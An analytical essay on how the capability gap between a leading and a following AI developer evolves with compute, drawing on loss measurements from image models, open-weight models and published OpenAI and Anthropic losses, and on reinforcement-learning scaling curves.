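Fogelson and colleagues' theorem covers any measure P that never falls as compute C grows, has no upper limit and is smooth enough to have a slope. The slope of P against log log C must also eventually only rise or only fall. For such a measure, the gap tends to zero if and only if P / log log C tends to zero. They call measures whose gaps close "meek" and all others "mighty", and show that the classification doesn't change if both budgets grow as powers of time instead of exponentially.

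The boundary between a shrinking and a growing capability gap is log C when the compute ratio is fixed and log log C when the budgets diverge. If capability is measured by the square root of log C, which lies between the two, the gap shrinks to zero at a fixed ratio but grows without limit if the leader's budget keeps growing faster. A conclusion about one kind of compute lead therefore may not apply to the other.

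In one of their illustrations, the leader's advantage over a follower grows when measured by task length but shrinks when measured by success rate on one-hour tasks. The illustration extends METR's finding that the length of task the best models complete half the time doubles about every seven months. A follower that spends a constant amount moves along the same trend at 55% of the speed, starting from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. With their constants, in March 2027 the leader completes half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours, and the follower completes half of those that take 1.3 hours. Four years later, these lengths have risen to about 1,300 hours for the leader and 18 hours for the follower. Over the same four years, the leader's advantage in success rate on tasks that take a person one hour falls from 33 percentage points to 7.

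## Does measured capability follow the loss?

The formulas for task length and skills assume a relationship between loss and ability. Few direct measurements of that relationship exist, and they come from image models, open-weight language models and, since November 2026, losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their own models.

### Image models near their floor

Henighan and colleagues found in 2020 that an ability can keep improving after the loss has almost stopped falling. They trained models to generate photographs of 32 × 32 pixels by predicting one colour value after another. They then *fine-tuned* the models (trained them further on a narrower task) to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into its 1,000 categories.

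For a generator with N parameters, their fitted loss is

L(N) = 2.20 + (N/63)^(−0.13) nats per token,

which gives:

| Parameters | Total loss | Reducible loss | Fall in total loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.484 | 0.284 | |
| 10 million | 2.411 | 0.211 | 3.0% |
| 100 million | 2.356 | 0.156 | 2.3% |
| 1 billion | 2.316 | 0.116 | 1.7% |

On a graph, the total loss levels off, even though each row removes 26% of the reducible loss. The classification loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability that a fine-tuned model gave to the right category) kept falling as a power law in model size, even for models whose generative loss was approaching its floor. The error rate also improved smoothly. The team concluded that the "last few bits" of the generative loss may contain significant information about what a picture shows.

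The arithmetic easily allows for that. A picture of this size has 3,072 tokens, so the billion-parameter model needs about 7,100 nats to encode one. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is 0.002 nats per token. Going from 100 million to a billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.040 nats per token, or 124 nats per picture. That is about 18 times the 6.9 nats needed for the category label, even though the loss curve looks almost flat at that point.

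So a flattening total loss is poor evidence that abilities have stopped improving. The result partly supports a multiplicative gap, because under a power law a fixed ratio between two model sizes gives a fixed ratio between their classification losses. But the difference between those losses still shrinks, so a company that sorts one fixed kind of photograph would see the two models converge.

The experiment also varied model size instead of compute. Every model got further training on labelled examples after pretraining, so the experiment measured what a generator can learn to do with that training, which may be more than it can do after pretraining alone.

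Henighan's team found that the loss on individual images fell with model size in the same way as the average over all of them, which is some evidence that the average doesn't hide large differences. Text seems less uniform, since Michaud and colleagues saw the loss on some tokens drop at one particular model size.

### Models with equal losses

If loss determines ability, two models with the same loss should be equally able whatever their size. This was roughly true when Henighan's team tested models on computer-generated mathematics problems harder than those in training. A model's performance on the harder problems depended mainly on its performance on problems like those in training, and model size made no difference once the team accounted for that.

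Language models of different sizes trained on the same text get about equal scores on many tests when their losses are equal. On some tests, scores stay at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, and then rise.

When a skill appears at a threshold loss, neither gap in loss describes the leader's advantage well, and a more useful measure is how much later the follower gets the skill. Suppose the threshold is a reducible loss of 0.08 nats. Under the Chinchilla refit, the leader reaches it with 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches it when the leader is at 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 17 months later if compute grows 5× a year. During those months only the leader has the skill, but the absolute gap shrinks from 0.041 to 0.027 nats and the multiplicative gap stays at 1.51.

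Many tasks don't follow a predictable curve. Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Capability also depends on the training text, since a model trained on more code may be better at programming than another model with the same loss on web pages.

Ivanov's analysis of 19 open-weight reasoning models is a harder test because the models came from several developers and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text written after the models' training data ended. The result was nearly the same for all three. This partly answers the criticism of OpenAI's loss figures that recent models may do well on code simply because developers now train them on more of it.

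Ivanov's good linear fit favours the absolute gap in loss, but differences in loss can't explain all of the differences in capability. At a fixed loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models.

Two developers with the same loss could therefore still be about 7 points apart if one were a year behind in everything that comes after pretraining. Ivanov infers that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress if the result also holds for the leading closed models, but calls that "far from given".

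### OpenAI's losses and the missing floor

OpenAI published losses for 13 models. Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing new mathematics. These are equivalent to choosing among 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens. The loss fell by 0.08 nats from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.15, not quite twice as much, from GPT-4 to the third model.

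How large the steps were in proportion depends on the entropy floor of OpenAI's code, which nobody has published. It must be below 0.76, since a model has reached that loss. If Pachocki is right that models will reach 0.68, it must be below that too. Here are four possibilities:

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Reducible loss removed from GPT-4 to the mathematical model | Effective compute needed for the second step |
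|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 25% | 5× |
| 0.50 | 16% | 37% | 13× |
| 0.60 | 21% | 48% | 41× |
| 0.65 | 24% | 58% | 125× |

The last column uses the refit's exponent of 0.178, which may not hold for this code. Even so, the implied compute varies 25-fold, so we can infer little from the losses alone.

The large gains in ability that accompanied these small steps suggest that a few hundredths of a nat can matter, but they don't establish that the proportional change caused the gains. If the floor is 0.30, the new mathematics came after OpenAI had removed only a quarter of GPT-4's reducible loss. If the floor is 0.65, it came after more than half had been removed. The same three numbers are consistent with each nat becoming more valuable near the floor, but also with later training having produced most of the gains.

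OpenAI also left out the models' training compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would be far more useful here because it would show how much loss a tenfold increase in compute removes at this scale. A plot against release date can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. If gw is right that OpenAI put two years of research into one model and then scaled up several times within about six months, the steep part of the curve reflects both.

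The measurements have problems. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out code is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

Mowshowitz also raises the concern that the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the early part of the curve could be too flat. For example, if the new tokens were 5% longer on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 nats per token would be 0.861 nats per old token. The difference of 0.043 nats is about seven times the apparent improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

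### Equal loss, different scores

Anthropic's reply to OpenAI set losses beside capability scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post by Kaplan, lists these figures for OpenAI's models, where AECI is Anthropic's variant of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

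The absolute gap in loss between GPT-4o and o3 is 0.002 nats, and the multiplicative gap is within 1% of 1 for any of the floors considered above. Neither gap predicts any of the 22-point difference in their scores, which is more than a year of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the best models overall.

GPT-4.5 fits the trend even less well. It has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3, so the model with the best pretraining is not necessarily the most capable.

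We would expect these equal losses if OpenAI built GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on similar pretrained models and the differences came from reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason first wouldn't reveal the difference either. OpenAI says, according to overfeed.news, that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, doesn't reduce perplexity. Such reasoning helps a model find a correct answer, but does little to help it predict what a programmer typed next.

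Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan still calls loss "an excellent research tool", because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection is to using loss as a limit on development. In oaoage's summary of the argument, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. A limit on loss could also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

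We can roughly estimate how many points the score gains per nat of loss reduction by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, since neither is a reasoning model. The loss fell by 0.028 nats and the score rose by 10 points, or about 3.6 points for every 0.01 nats. At that rate, gaining the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 through pretraining alone would have required the loss to fall by 0.062 nats. OpenAI's loss was falling by 0.022 nats a year at the time, so reinforcement learning raised the score by as much as almost three years of falling loss would have. The estimate of points per nat is probably too high, because OpenAI may also have improved its other training between the two releases. With a lower estimate, the contribution of reinforcement learning would equal even more years of falling loss.

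### Loss and capability sped up at different times

If capability followed the loss, scores should have risen faster when the loss fell faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026. Other ways of fitting the trend give estimates from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's later work.

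No matching change appeared in Epoch AI's capability index or in a similar index that METR maintains. At 3.6 points for every 0.01 nats, a fall of 0.022 nats a year corresponds to about 8 points a year, and a fall of 0.156 nats a year corresponds to 56. An acceleration that large would have been obvious. Even if the true rate is only a quarter as high, the change should have added about 12 points a year to a trend of 16.6 points a year.

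The speed-up that nostalgebraist found in OpenAI's capability scores came in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and the company's loss was hardly changing. Later, the loss began to fall faster, but the capability index did not speed up.

On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested as a possible explanation that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning for longer. A model that gets better at this can score higher even if its pretrained version predicts text no better than before. The capability indices let models use many tokens, so their scores depend on both abilities, while the loss measures only text prediction. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and according to Techkoll, it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

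Some earlier evidence fits the hypothesis. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a change of pace around the arrival of reasoning models and found no acceleration on one of its four measures. That measure used WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If much of the speed-up came from models making better use of long working time, it should be smaller on a test with these limits. Epoch AI offers a related explanation, that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted settings. Under either explanation, better text prediction wasn't the main cause of the 2024 acceleration.

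Capability gains may also lag behind improvements in loss. Pachocki describes other training methods as ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If he is right, a better pretrained model shows its full capability only after its developer has adapted the later training to it. OpenAI's scores could then rise in 2027 to the level expected from its loss, though nobody can check this yet.

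Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was relatively flat. At the end of the curve, an internal model from November 2026 had both a much lower loss than earlier models and, as 机器之心 reports, a markedly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. This single case isn't enough to separate the effect of the model's pretraining from that of its later training.

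The index does give some support to a lasting lead, independent of loss. Since 2024 it has risen roughly in a straight line over time, while training compute has grown by a constant factor each year. The index is therefore close to linear in the logarithm of compute, so a fixed compute ratio gives a constant gap in points. With shared improvements in algorithms, a tenfold ratio meant a lag of 10 months. At 16.6 points a year, that is a gap of about 14 points, however small the difference in loss becomes.

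The straight line combines the effects of more pretraining compute, more reinforcement learning and better methods, which weakens that inference. If only pretraining compute stays in a fixed ratio, the gap in points could grow or shrink. The units are also partly a matter of choice, so a constant gap of 14 points is a constant gap in capability only if 14 points represent about the same difference in capability near the top of the scale as near the bottom.

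### A fixed ratio in reinforcement learning

Since reinforcement learning adds so much capability, the leader's advantage depends on how much compute each developer uses for it and how much capability that compute adds. The ratio between developers' reinforcement learning compute may differ from the ratio for pretraining. A developer with a tenth of the leader's total compute could match the leader's reinforcement learning compute by training a smaller base model, as long as the leader doesn't use more in response.

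Some developers report steady returns. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training method with long, log-linear improvement, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to performance. If two developers followed the same log-linear trend and one always used ten times as much compute, the gap between their scores would stay constant. Elo ratings in Connect Four behave the same way until play becomes perfect.

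A score out of 100% can't follow a straight line forever. A curve that levels off is more realistic for a fixed set of tasks:

S = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

S₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. M is the amount of compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging gives

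(S − S₀) / (A − S) = (C/M)^B.

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. If the leader always has r times the follower's compute, this quantity is always r^B times as large for the leader, even as the two scores converge.

For illustration, suppose models score 14% before reinforcement learning, the ceiling is 80%, B is 0.5 and the leader spends ten times as much as the follower:

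| Leader's compute | Leader's score | Follower's score | Difference in points | Follower's distance from the ceiling divided by the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 47.0% | 29.9% | 17.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 M | 64.1% | 47.0% | 17.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 M | 74.0% | 64.1% | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 M | 78.0% | 74.0% | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The difference peaks between the first two rows, at 18.5 points, and then shrinks towards zero. The ratio in the last column rises towards 10^0.5, or 3.2. Far along the curve, the distance from the ceiling is nearly a power law in compute, so it behaves like reducible loss above the entropy floor. With a fixed compute ratio, the difference and the ratio therefore give different pictures of the gap, as before. The two developers' scores become almost equal, while the follower still fails about three times as many of the tasks that a model could learn with more training.

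The leader and the follower may have different ceilings. If the leader's is 85% and the follower's is 80%, the difference in their scores approaches 5 points, and more compute won't remove it. Pretraining could be one reason the ceilings differ. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting the model use it. On that account, reinforcement learning can't do much to make up for knowledge the pretrained model never acquired, so a small gap in loss could lower the follower's ceiling on some tasks. As the two losses converged, the ceilings would probably converge too, except on tasks that depend on rare knowledge.

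Developers also stop training on a set of tasks once their models can do most of them. Suppose the leader switches to harder tasks whenever its compute reaches 10 M, and that M is ten times as high for the new tasks. After each switch, the leader is back in the first row of the table, 17 points ahead of the follower. If both developers keep switching at the same time, the difference never falls below 17 points, although it approaches zero on every old set of tasks.
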